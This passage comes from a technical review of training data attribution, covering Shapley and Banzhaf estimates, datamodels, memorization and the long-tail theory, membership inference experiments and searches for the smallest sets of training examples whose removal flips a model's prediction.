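Wang and Jia estimate Banzhaf values from random subsets as Feldman and Zhang do, by subtracting the average model performance over subsets without example i from the average over subsets with it. This works for any fixed inclusion probability, although Wang and Jia say that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that allows it. When examples enter the subset independently, the other examples have the same distribution whether or not i is present, so the difference between the two averages is the average contribution of i. The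 method does not work for the Shapley value because the inclusion probability p varies between subsets, so subsets that contain i tend to include more of the other examples. Lin and colleagues correct for this by weighting each example by 1/p when it is present and −1/(1 − p) when it is absent. These weights have infinite variance if p can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so in practice Lin and colleagues restrict the range of p and approximate the Shapley value.

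In an experiment on 20 CIFAR-10 images, Wang and Jia computed each score five times with different training seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. The variation came only from training noise. If the repetitions used the same random subsets, they also shared any error from the choice of subsets, and drawing new subsets each time would lower the correlation.

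A stable ranking isn't always the most useful one. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabeled examples in 13 datasets, the Banzhaf value did best on six and the Shapley value on three. On one of those three, a fraud dataset, the Shapley value had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.65, against 0.47 for Banzhaf.

### Choosing the subset size

The variance of a score is proportional to 1/(a(1 − a)), where a is the fraction of the data each subset keeps, so half-size subsets need the fewest runs for a given precision. Keeping 70% of the data takes 1.19 times as many runs as keeping half, 90% takes 2.8 times as many, and 99% takes 25 times as many. Larger subsets also take longer to train on. With a fixed number of epochs, keeping 70% takes about 1.7 times as much total computation as keeping half.

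Larger subsets reduce bias. A subsampled score measures what an example is worth in a smaller dataset, where fewer other examples can do the same job. The difference from its worth in the full dataset can be large when there are duplicates. Suppose a model answers a query correctly if its training set contains at least one of g identical examples. Adding one copy matters only when the other g − 1 are absent, so its subsampled influence is (1 − a)^(g−1). If the query instead requires g different examples together, each one matters only when the others are present, so its influence is a^(g−1). The Shapley value of each example is 1/g in both cases.

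| What the query requires | Leave-one-out | 90% kept | 70% kept | 50% kept (Banzhaf) | 10% kept | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular example | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either of 2 copies | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Any of 5 copies | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| All of 5 different examples | 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |

Each value in a row is the correct answer to a different question. Leave-one-out measures what happens if a website withdraws one page, and the correct value is zero if a copy remains. Finding all the pages that taught the model a fact requires small subsets, because a larger subset that leaves out one page is likely to include a copy of it, which hides the page's effect.

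The best subset size for detecting an effect also depends on how many substitutes an example has. Suppose each subset contains a fraction a of the training set, and training noise is the same at every size. The number of runs needed to detect the effect of one of g copies is then proportional to 1/(a(1 − a)^(2g−1)). The number is smallest at a = 1/(2g), which is one half for a unique example and one tenth for five copies. With five copies, random halves require about 40 times as many runs as random tenths.

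Ilyas and colleagues observed the same pattern in real images. For one CIFAR-10 photo, the datamodel fitted on 10% subsets gave its largest coefficients to a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel fitted on 50% subsets missed. For other photos, the larger subsets worked better. They suggest that small subsets suit typical images, which depend on large groups of training examples, and large subsets suit unusual images that depend on a few. A small subset rarely includes all of those few examples, and a model trained on it may misclassify the unusual image whether or not it does.

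Lin and colleagues found that large datasets can completely hide an effect. In a test on CIFAR-10 data with maliciously planted images, removing a random half of the training set did not change the model's response to the attack. The response changed mainly when between 10% and 50% of the data remained. They therefore recommend drawing subsets of several sizes, since nobody knows in advance which sizes will reveal an effect.

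Nearest-neighbor classifiers, which predict a label from the K most similar training examples, show this exactly. *Scalability vs. Utility* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proves that leave-one-out scores are zero for every example outside the K nearest. With K = 5 and 50,000 examples, 49,995 score zero for a given query, even though the sixth nearest would count toward the prediction if one of the first five were missing. The Shapley value can still rank those examples. The paper also proves upper limits on both scores for training methods that protect privacy by restricting the effect of any one example. Both limits shrink as the dataset grows, and the leave-one-out limit shrinks faster. This second result is weaker support for the Shapley value, because an upper limit doesn't show how large the actual scores are.

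Feldman and Zhang trained on random subsets containing 70% of the data as a compromise between bias and variance. Experimenters who want to approximate leave-one-out but only have enough compute for half-size subsets can check the bias by also training some models on 75% or 90% of the data. If an example's score falls steeply as the subsets grow, this indicates that other examples can substitute for it.

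### When effects do not add up

A linear datamodel has one number per example, so it cannot represent examples that substitute for each other or are useful only together. It misses more of the effect when the group is larger. If each subset is a random half of the training set and any one copy of an example is enough, the best linear function explains 67% of the variance caused by two copies, but only 16% with five.

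Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, give a way to estimate this error without fitting a datamodel. The underlying idea, noise stability, is to compare models trained on overlapping subsets. Draw a random half of the data, then make a second half by keeping each example's in-or-out status with probability r and drawing it again otherwise. Train a model on each with separate seeds. Over many such pairs, the covariance of the two outputs is

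r W₁ + r² W₂ + r³ W₃ + …

where W₁ is the variance from single examples, W₂ the variance from interactions between two examples, and so on. If effects add up, only W₁ is above zero, and halving r halves the covariance. For two copies W₁ = 1/8 and W₂ = 1/16, so going from r = 1 to r = ½ reduces the covariance from 0.188 to 0.078, where purely additive effects would give 0.094. Training noise does not bias the result because the seeds are independent.

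Adding a coefficient for every pair of examples would capture some interactions, but 50,000 examples form 1.25 billion pairs. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use products instead. One of their two models has the form

predicted output = Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ)

where j runs over groups of training examples and r over a small number of products. A query that needs four groups together takes a single product, z₁z₂z₃z₄, while a pairwise model cannot represent it at all. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of groups times the number of products. Their second model links the groups in a chain, which suits substitutes that are next to each other in the chain.

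They tested both on small networks resembling language models that had to combine three arithmetic steps. The training data came in 24 groups, several of which taught the same step. The table gives the scaled prediction error on unseen subsets (lower is better).

| Datamodel | 512 training subsets | 1,024 training subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Pairwise | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| Radial kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 |
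| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| Chain | 0.188 | 0.071 |

Doubling the number of runs hardly helped the linear datamodel, so most of its error came from interactions rather than too little data. The task was designed to have strong interactions. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, the share of variance explained rose less, from 0.58 with the linear datamodel to 0.67 with the sum of products. In a news classification task, the chain reduced the typical error in estimated Banzhaf values only from 0.170 to 0.163. The controlled tasks had at most 24 groups, so they do not show whether the method works with thousands of separate examples.

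Interactions also seem to matter in the initial training of language models. *GRASP* (2026) describes a method that ranks subsets of web data before training by modeling interactions between the texts. In retraining tests, it ranked subsets more accurately than methods that ignore interactions. The researchers repeated the training for 30 of the subsets with three seeds, using science questions as queries, and found that training noise did not explain the difference.

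## What the scores of single examples have shown

Image classifiers usually reproduce the labels of 95 to 100% of their training images, even when they do much worse on new ones. Some of the training labels are wrong, and a network can reproduce those only by memorizing them, since nothing else in the data predicts them. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman proposed that memorizing labels improves accuracy on new data when the data contain many rare kinds of examples. Feldman and Zhang developed their memorization and influence scores to test this long-tail theory.

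### The long-tail theory

The theory treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photos of buses taken from above. Most subpopulations are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data. A learner must see at least one member of a subpopulation to do well on it.

If 1,000 training images come from a source in which 100 rare subpopulations each make up 0.1% of the images, about 37 of those subpopulations will appear exactly once. Those 37 also make up 3.7% of new images, so a learner that ignores its single examples of them can lose up to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy. The training set might also include 37 odd images with wrong labels, each seen only once, which the learner can't distinguish from the useful examples. Memorizing a wrong label does little harm because few new images resemble the odd image, so the learner does best by memorizing all 74 labels.

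*SoK*, a survey of memorization research by Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), points out that useful and useless examples both get high memorization scores. Only the useful ones have a large influence on at least one test example. The theory therefore predicts many pairs in which one memorized training example largely determines the result on one test example, but proofs alone cannot show whether this happens in practice. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes a later proof that near-optimal learners must memorize examples that are the only ones of their kind, but says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

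### Test images that depend on one training image

Memorization was common in two of the three datasets that Feldman and Zhang tested. About 36% of CIFAR-100 training images had a memorization score above 0.25, and about 32% of ImageNet training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing those ImageNet images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random 32%. The gap is small partly because the memorized images include mislabeled images and outliers that don't help the model classify test images, and because a random selection also contains memorized images.

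Links between individual images are a more direct test of the theory. Feldman and Zhang counted a training image and a test image as linked when they had the same label, the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Linked pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
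| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Chance cannot explain these numbers. With 2,000 models, an ImageNet influence estimate has a standard error of at most 0.024, so the estimate for an unrelated pair would have to be off by at least six standard errors to reach 0.15. We would expect that less than once among about 64 million same-label pairs. The last column depends on the threshold, because a test image with one strong link may have several weaker ones below 0.15.

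Feldman and Zhang then removed all the linked training images from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and trained 100 new models. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Removing 1,015 random images would lower accuracy by only about 0.26 points, at the average rate of 0.00025 points per image from the last section.

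However, the researchers chose these training images for their links to this particular test set. The other 9,112 test images account for only 0.16 points of the drop, about as much as a random removal would cause. A new test set would contain different rare images, which would depend partly on other memorized training images, so removing the same 1,015 would probably cause a smaller drop. The experiment confirms that the links are real, but it does not show that these particular images are unusually valuable for new data.

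### Are the links just near-duplicates?

CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicate photos. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, memorizing the training copy raises the test score without helping on any new image. Feldman and Zhang inspected the linked pairs of training and test photos and found that those with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked very similar but did not come from the same series.

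A rough calculation suggests that near-duplicates could account for about half of the effect, but not all of it. The affected test images lost 26.8 points on average. If 80% of the links are below 0.4, and each of these accounts for at least 15 points, they contribute at least 0.8 × 15 = 12 points, or 45% of the loss. The near-duplicates' share could be higher than this implies, because they are particularly common in CIFAR-100 and the 80% figure covers all three datasets. Repeating the removal without the near-duplicate pairs would give a firmer answer.

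A memorized example can also help with test inputs that don't closely resemble it. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add up the values of three handwritten characters, some of which appeared only once in the training data. Networks that processed each character separately could add two of these rare characters, even though the combination never appeared in the training data. Networks that processed all three characters as one image did much worse, and so did networks whose training settings discouraged memorization. A search for strongly linked pairs of training and test examples can miss this benefit, because the test input depends on several training examples at once.

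The scores depend little on the choice of network. Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 estimates with four architectures, training 2,000 models for each estimate. Two sets of models with the same architecture gave closely matching memorization scores, and their influence estimates for selected pairs differed by less than 0.015 on average. Different architectures gave similar sets of memorized images and linked pairs, with less agreement when their accuracies differed more. All four were convolutional networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about other types of model.

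### What happens when the most exposed examples are removed

Scores that are stable for one dataset can change when the dataset changes. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) scored each CIFAR-10 image by how often a membership inference attack correctly determined whether a model had trained on it. The attack, LiRA, uses models trained on random halves of the data. It measures the gap between the two highest logits in models trained with the image and in models trained without it, and fits a normal distribution to the gaps in each group. It then checks which distribution better matches the gap in the model under attack. If a model has memorized an image, the two distributions are far apart and the attack usually succeeds.

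Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 models, each taking 16 seconds on one graphics processor. They removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on the remaining 45,000 and scored those images again. The table gives the share of training images that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of other images.

| Images attacked | Images identified |
|---|---|
| All 50,000, before the removal | 1.5% |
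| The 45,000 to be kept, before the removal | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after the removal | 0.6% |

The removal should have reduced the rate by a factor of 15, but it only roughly halved it, because images that had been safe were now exposed. Carlini and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, and they tested four other explanations:

- Noise in the scores: two separate sets of 100,000 models gave scores with a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same.
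- A smaller dataset: removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, barely changed the attack's success.
- Limited room for memorization: if the removal had freed up capacity, filling it again should have protected the remaining images. Adding 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with random labels did not.
- Duplicates: the effect remained after the removal of 5,275 near-duplicate images.

They explain this by saying that unusual images mask one another. An unusual image seems less exposed while a few similar ones are in the training data, because a model can learn partly from those. To check this, they took the ten images whose exposure had risen most, leaving out duplicates. Removing all 5,000 images had raised the attack's advantage over guessing (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect success) on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing only the 25 most influential images for each target raised it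 by 0.22, more than half as much. For ten random images, removing the 25 most influential raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42.

An example's importance depends on the other examples in the dataset. An image can have a low score in one dataset and a high score in another that differs by 25 images, even if both scores are almost free of noise.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a similar effect in language models. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL on Wikipedia text containing email addresses that each appeared once. They collected the addresses the model produced in response to 25,000 fixed prompts, removed them from the data, and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model produced other addresses, and it took four rounds of removal and retraining before no more appeared.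 Five models retrained on the unchanged data consistently produced fewer new addresses, so training noise does not explain the result.

Removing a random tenth of the addresses also led the model to reveal others it had not revealed before, whereas random removals had almost no effect on the image classifiers. Adding addresses could expose existing ones too. The experimenters compared models trained on more addresses with models trained on fewer, sampling responses at random. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the ones both had trained on. Deleting one person's data can therefore change how exposed other people's data is.

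### Memorized documents in language models

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied Feldman and Zhang's method to text. They trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters each on each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. Each model trained for 60 epochs on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. A document's score is the share of its tokens that models trained on it predict correctly, minus the share for models not trained on it.

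On news, the models correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in their training documents and 31.1% in new ones. The difference between these accuracies gives an average score of about 0.165. About 15% of news documents scored above 0.2 at some point in training, and only 0.5% never exceeded 0.1. These scores are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary language-model training, because the models saw each document 60 times and started to overfit after about five epochs. Rankings from separate sets of models were already very similar with 96 models per set.

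The highest scores went to unusual text, such as tables, passages in capital letters and documents in several languages. Articles about specific events scored lower, and automatically generated stock reports scored near zero. Documents with a score above 0.4 tended to have less influence on new documents than those with somewhat lower scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these high-scoring documents are low-quality text from which a model learns nothing it can use elsewhere. This fits the long-tail theory, in which learners memorize useless examples along with useful ones.

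The strongest links between training and validation documents support the near-duplicate explanation. The strongest link the researchers show, with an influence of 0.378, was between two copies of the same article. Nearly identical reports on two websites had an influence of 0.121, and differently worded reports of the same hockey game had 0.067. The researchers saw no connection between documents when the influence was below 0.02. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the long-tail theory on language tasks, but it measured memorization with influence functions, so its results are less direct evidence than results from retraining.

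Copies within the training data, by contrast, lower a document's score. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured this by fine-tuning GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 formed 100 groups of five, and in each group four of the answers differed from the fifth by one replaced token.

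| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in a record's loss when it is left out | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the true one (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The models reproduced the near-duplicated answers about five times as well, even though each record's own score was only a third as high. A model can therefore repeat a text even if its memorization score is low. The ratio in the last row is a better warning sign, because a value near 1 means that another example has almost the same effect. In 1,000 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Meeus and colleagues found a photo with an influence of 0.6680 on itself and a near-duplicate with an influence of 0.6681 on the same photo.

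Even removing every exact copy of a passage from the training data may not stop a model from reproducing it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted all exact copies of these passages and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Some of these had near-duplicates or shorter overlaps elsewhere in the data, while others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. Deleting partial matches as well reduced the share to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test with 1,000 passages and OLMo-2-1B, an open language model, and also found that the model could still complete a significant fraction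 after exact copies were removed.

### Detecting a text that a model saw once

Large language models are often trained on a text only once, which has a much weaker effect than training on it for 60 epochs. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They ran LiRA with 128 comparison models per attack and measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text that wasn't in the training set. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

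After one epoch on a typical amount of data for the model's size, the attack's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, with no steady trend as models grew. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. For many individual texts, the attack was close to guessing, and its result could change with the random seed. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be training texts, 713 were. The model was still very unlikely to reproduce any of them. Even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

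In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of single documents in a much larger run. They used OLMo 2 1B, which the Allen Institute for AI had trained on 4 trillion tokens and then, in a final stage, on 50 billion. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents of similar type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. They then reran the final stage with the chosen documents in place of some of the original text, and compared the result with the institute's own run, which used the same seed and otherwise the same data.

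In 4,832 pairs of new documents, one of each pair was inserted into the training data once. The inserted document gained an average of 0.0221 more in log-likelihood per token than its partner, or about 2% more probability per token, and it gained more in 85.4% of pairs. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the researchers could detect only 3.8% of the inserted documents, or 8.8% after adjusting for how noisy each document's score was. With a separate threshold for each type of document, these shares rose to 16.5% and 31.4%. The average effects were similar for short question-and-answer posts and scientific papers, but the posts were much easier to detect because their scores varied less.

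The inserted documents affected one another and the rest of the text, which was a larger problem here than training noise. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had held out still gained 0.042 per token, because the model had seen thousands of similar papers. Being inserted added less, 0.023. Deleting one document at a time would avoid this problem but take far more computation. As for noise, two official runs with different seeds differed by a standard deviation of only 0.0075 on text inserted in neither, about a third of the average effect. This is far less noise than in the image experiments, probably because both runs started from the same trained weights and each score averages over many tokens.

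The effect of repeated copies grew almost in proportion to their number, as the results for scientific papers show.

| Copies inserted | Effect per token | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The detection rates for two or more copies are imprecise, because they come from about 100 pairs each.

The time of insertion made little difference by the end of the run, because documents inserted later had a smaller initial effect but kept more of it. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the final stage had an initial effect of 0.084, of which at most 21% remained. Those inserted in the last sixth had an initial effect of only 0.022, because the learning rate was lower by then, but up to 82% of it remained, so both groups ended at about 0.018.

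Banaei and colleagues also put both models through the institute's later training, which turns the base model into a chatbot. The average effect of inserting a document fell by only 11%. However, the effects on individual pairs before and after this training had a correlation of 0.32, so the documents that affected the base model most often differed from those that affected the chatbot most.

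## Removing groups and finding what a prediction depends on

An example can have almost no leave-one-out influence and still belong to a small group that determines the prediction. If two examples contain the same information, the model can still learn it when only one is deleted. Experimenters therefore have to delete examples in groups to find what a prediction depends on.

### Two points that cover for each other

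Suppose a model fits a line by least squares to five training points, written as (x, label): (−1, −1), (0, −1), (1, −1) and two copies of (10, +1). It predicts +1 where the line is above zero and −1 where it is below, and we query it at x = 6.

| Deleted | Height of the line at x = 6 | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.193 | +1 |
| One copy of (10, +1) | +0.182 | +1 |
| Both copies | −1.000 | −1 |

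Each copy has a leave-one-out influence of 0.012, so adding the two scores predicts that deleting both would change the height by 0.023. Deleting both actually changes it by 1.193 and flips the label.

The argument with the sliding point from the first section explains the gap. If c identical points slide together, the line follows them by ch times the distance, where h is the leverage of one copy, so their common residual is (1 − ch) times the distance. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the resulting ratio:

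(effect of deleting all c copies) / (effect of deleting one) = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

Here h is 0.495 and the ratio is 103. The ratio always exceeds c and grows without limit as ch approaches 1, which happens when the copies almost completely determine the line at their position. Deleting one example at a time is therefore most misleading for the groups that constrain the model most.

### Two facts that matter only together

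Suppose a language model is asked which country Ana lives in. One training text contains the fact that Ana lives in Lund, and another contains the fact that Lund is in Sweden. The model answers correctly only if it was trained on both texts. Deleting either text lowers correctness from 1 to 0, and so does deleting both. Summing the two texts' individual scores predicts a drop of 2, which is impossible. If a dataset contains neither text, adding just one of them doesn't change correctness.

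Many real predictions probably combine both patterns. Heidari and colleagues write the case where a model needs at least one example from each of several groups G₁, G₂, … as

correct = Πₕ [1 − Πⱼ (1 − zⱼ)]

where h runs over the groups, j over the examples in group h, and zⱼ is 1 if example j is in the training set and 0 if not. If three texts mention Ana's city and two mention its country, every single deletion has an effect of zero. The smallest set whose removal makes the answer wrong consists of the two texts about the country.

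### Searching for the smallest set that flips a prediction

Ilyas and colleagues call this smallest set the data support of a query. They count a query as misclassified when its average hard margin over training runs is below zero. Trying every set is out of the question, since there are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 40 images from 50,000. They search as follows:

1. Score every training example for the query, using the coefficients of its datamodel.
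2. Remove the k examples with the highest scores, for k = 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280.
3. Train 20 models on each reduced dataset and average their margins on the query.
4. Estimate the k at which the average margin crosses zero, assuming that it falls steadily as k grows.
5. Remove 20% more examples than this estimate, retrain and check that the models misclassify the query on average.

The search covered 300 random test images from CIFAR-10. It used 20 training runs at each of eight set sizes per image, or 48,000 runs in total, in addition to the 300,000 used to build the datamodels. Removing fewer than 100 chosen training images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to cause a misclassification for more than a quarter of the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. About half needed 250 or fewer removals, although the paper's introduction puts that figure below 200.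 Models trained on all the data already misclassify about 7% of test images, and any such images in the sample are counted among the most fragile.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the search with other ways of choosing what to remove: random images of the same class, the images most similar to the query in a trained network's internal representation, influence functions and TracIn. All of them needed far larger sets than datamodels did. With the best alternative, flipping a fifth of the predictions took the removal of over 600 training images per query image. The alternatives use much less computation than datamodels, but more computation might not have helped, since averaging the similarity ranking over up to 1,000 models made no noticeable difference.

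Relabeling training images changes predictions more easily than deleting them, because mislabeled images train the model toward the wrong answer. For half of the test images, giving 35 training images a chosen wrong label flipped the prediction. A prediction that flips when some training images are relabeled may still stay the same when those images are deleted.

### Why the result is an upper bound

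If removing k examples and retraining flips the prediction, the smallest set that can flip it has at most k members. A smaller set might also work, because the search tries only one set of each size. For the same reason, if the prediction doesn't flip, a different set of k examples might still have flipped it.

The five-point example shows how a search that ranks points by their single effects can miss the right set. Deleting (−1, −1) lowers the line at x = 6 by 0.036, more than any other single deletion and three times as much as deleting one copy. Removing the two points with the largest single effects, (−1, −1) and one copy, leaves the line at +0.154 and the label unchanged, whereas removing both copies flips the label. The single effects here are exact, so better estimates of them would not help.

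An adaptive search removes the top example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. Hu and colleagues compared it with one-time ranking on the concrete-strength data, a tabular classification task and a small network trained on MNIST. The adaptive search found sets with larger average effects at every size tested. However, it requires refitting after each removal and can still miss copies. In the five-point example, it removes (−1, −1) and then (0, −1), which leaves the line at +0.111. Hu and colleagues note that a closely related search problem is computationally intractable in general, even for linear regression. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) gives examples of searches failing on ordinary datasets, where dropping a small share of the data changes a conclusion.

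The smallest set of examples whose removal changes a prediction may not be unique. If two texts name Ana's city and two others name the country, removing either pair makes the answer wrong. An experimenter who finds one pair can't conclude that the answer depends more on those two texts than on the other two.

### Confirming k with new seeds

The estimated k needs a separate check because the average margin at that point is close to zero. When Ilyas and colleagues removed exactly the estimated number of images, retrained models misclassified only 67% of the queries on average. Removing 20% more images raised this to 92%, so the larger number gives a slightly looser but much more reliable bound.

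A single retrained model is a poor check of whether a removal flips a prediction. Suppose the margin after a removal averages +0.3 over seeds, with a standard deviation of 1. The removal has not flipped the prediction on average, but 38% of individual models misclassify the query. The average of 20 models falls below zero only 9% of the time. The confirming runs should use new seeds, as with candidates chosen for their high scores.

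The average margin can be negative even when most models classify the query correctly, because a few very negative margins can outweigh many slightly positive ones. Reporting both the average margin and the share of models that misclassify the query avoids this ambiguity.

### Flipping the predictions of text classifiers

In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) ran a similar search without training thousands of models. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier with a single best solution, so training noise did not affect the results. The inputs were word counts or features from the language model BERT.

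Their simple method uses influence functions to estimate how much deleting each training example would change the predicted probability. It then adds up the largest estimates until the total change is enough to move the prediction across the classification threshold. An iterative version updates the model as if the chosen examples were gone, scores those examples again and looks for a smaller set among them. The table gives the results with BERT features, and its percentages are of all test examples.

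| Task | Method found a set | Prediction flipped, simple | Prediction flipped, iterative | Average set size, simple | Average set size, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 79% | 76% | 72% | 484 | 303 |
| Essay grades | 9% | 9% | 8% | 484 | 135 |
| Emotions | 83% | 78% | 71% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech | 53% | 49% | 44% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweets | 90% | 73% | 68% | 858 | 569 |

Yang and colleagues write that removing a set found by the iterative method almost always flips the prediction. That is a fair description of their results with word-count features, where retraining flipped the prediction for 90 to 100% of the sets. With BERT features, it did so for 91% of the sets for movie reviews but only 76% for tweets. The iterative method's sets fail more often because they are smaller and leave less room for error. The same trade-off between set size and reliability led Ilyas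 and colleagues to remove an extra 20%.

For most essays the method found no set, because even the summed estimates for the whole training set did not cross the threshold. This does not show that the grades were robust, since the sum may be a poor estimate of the effect of removing so many examples.

Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use these sets to contest automated decisions. In one case, the classifier wrongly labeled a positive film review as negative. Removing a single negative review from the training data corrected the label, though the two reviews had little in common except that both mentioned sex and drugs. They also found that small removals would flip many predictions the model made with high confidence, so confidence alone is not enough to tell whether a prediction is fragile in this way. They acknowledge that several different sets might each flip the same prediction,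 which weakens the proposal. A company could answer a complaint about one set by pointing to another that also flips the prediction but has nothing wrong in it.

### When single scores add up

Summed datamodel coefficients can predict the effect of removing a group well. Ilyas and colleagues removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in several ways, and compared the measured change in margin with the sum of the coefficients. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. These correlations are partly due to the range of set sizes, because removing more of the important images has a larger effect. For sets of 2,560 to 10,240 images, the predictions were less precise, although the correlation stayed high. Removing up to 2,560 images with coefficients of zero had a negligible effect, as predicted.

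Datamodel coefficients have an advantage over leave-one-out scores here because they average an example's effect over random subsets, some of which already lack its substitutes. With random halves of the training set, two interchangeable copies score ½ each, which adds up to 1, the true effect of removing both. The sum falls to 0.31 with five copies and 0.02 with ten, although removing all the copies still has an effect of 1. Saunshi and colleagues point out that the error of a sum can grow exponentially with the size of the group, as it does in this example.

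In estimates across 1,000 test examples, linear datamodels fit well where models were confidently right or wrong, and poorly near the decision boundary. A search for a set of training examples whose removal flips a prediction ends at that boundary, so the datamodel is least reliable where the search uses it to choose k, the number of examples to remove. It is better suited to finding candidate sets that can then be tested by retraining.

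Groups of similar examples are the hardest case. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, built such groups for six combinations of dataset and model, and measured the effect of removing each group by retraining. The rank correlation between summed influence estimates and measured effects ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on the harder combinations. They then added a term for every pair of examples in the group S:

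influence(S) ≈ Σᵢ influence(i) + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢᵀ H δⱼ

where δᵢ is the estimated shift in the weights from deleting example i, and H is the curvature of the loss on the test data. The new term is positive when two deletions push the model in similar directions. It improved the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67.

For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that the sign of a pair's term depends on the labels. Two similar examples with the same label provide overlapping evidence, so removing both does more harm than the sum predicts. Two similar examples with different labels help place the boundary between the classes, and removing both does less harm than the sum predicts.

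The correction can fail because it still assumes that shifts in the weights add up. In the five-point regression, the output is the height of the line, which is linear in the weights, so the output's curvature H is zero. The correction is then also zero, and the estimate misses nearly all of the joint effect of the two copies.

Adding up scores also leads to poor choices of training data, because the examples with the highest scores are often near-duplicates. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples, selected in different ways. Over seven tasks, the model averaged 63.0 with a random selection, 57.3 with the examples that had the highest individual scores, and 66.9 with a selection that penalized overlap.

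A datamodel that predicts random subsets well may still predict a targeted removal poorly. Heidari and colleagues removed every source of one arithmetic step from the training data of their small networks and used each datamodel to predict the effect. The typical error was 2.74 for the linear datamodel, 2.13 for the pairwise one and 1.40 for their chain model. A polynomial with interactions of up to three groups had only about half the linear model's error on ordinary subsets, but a larger error, 3.87, on these removals. If a step has three sources, a random half of the data lacks all of them only one time in eight, so datamodels are fitted to few examples of such a removal.

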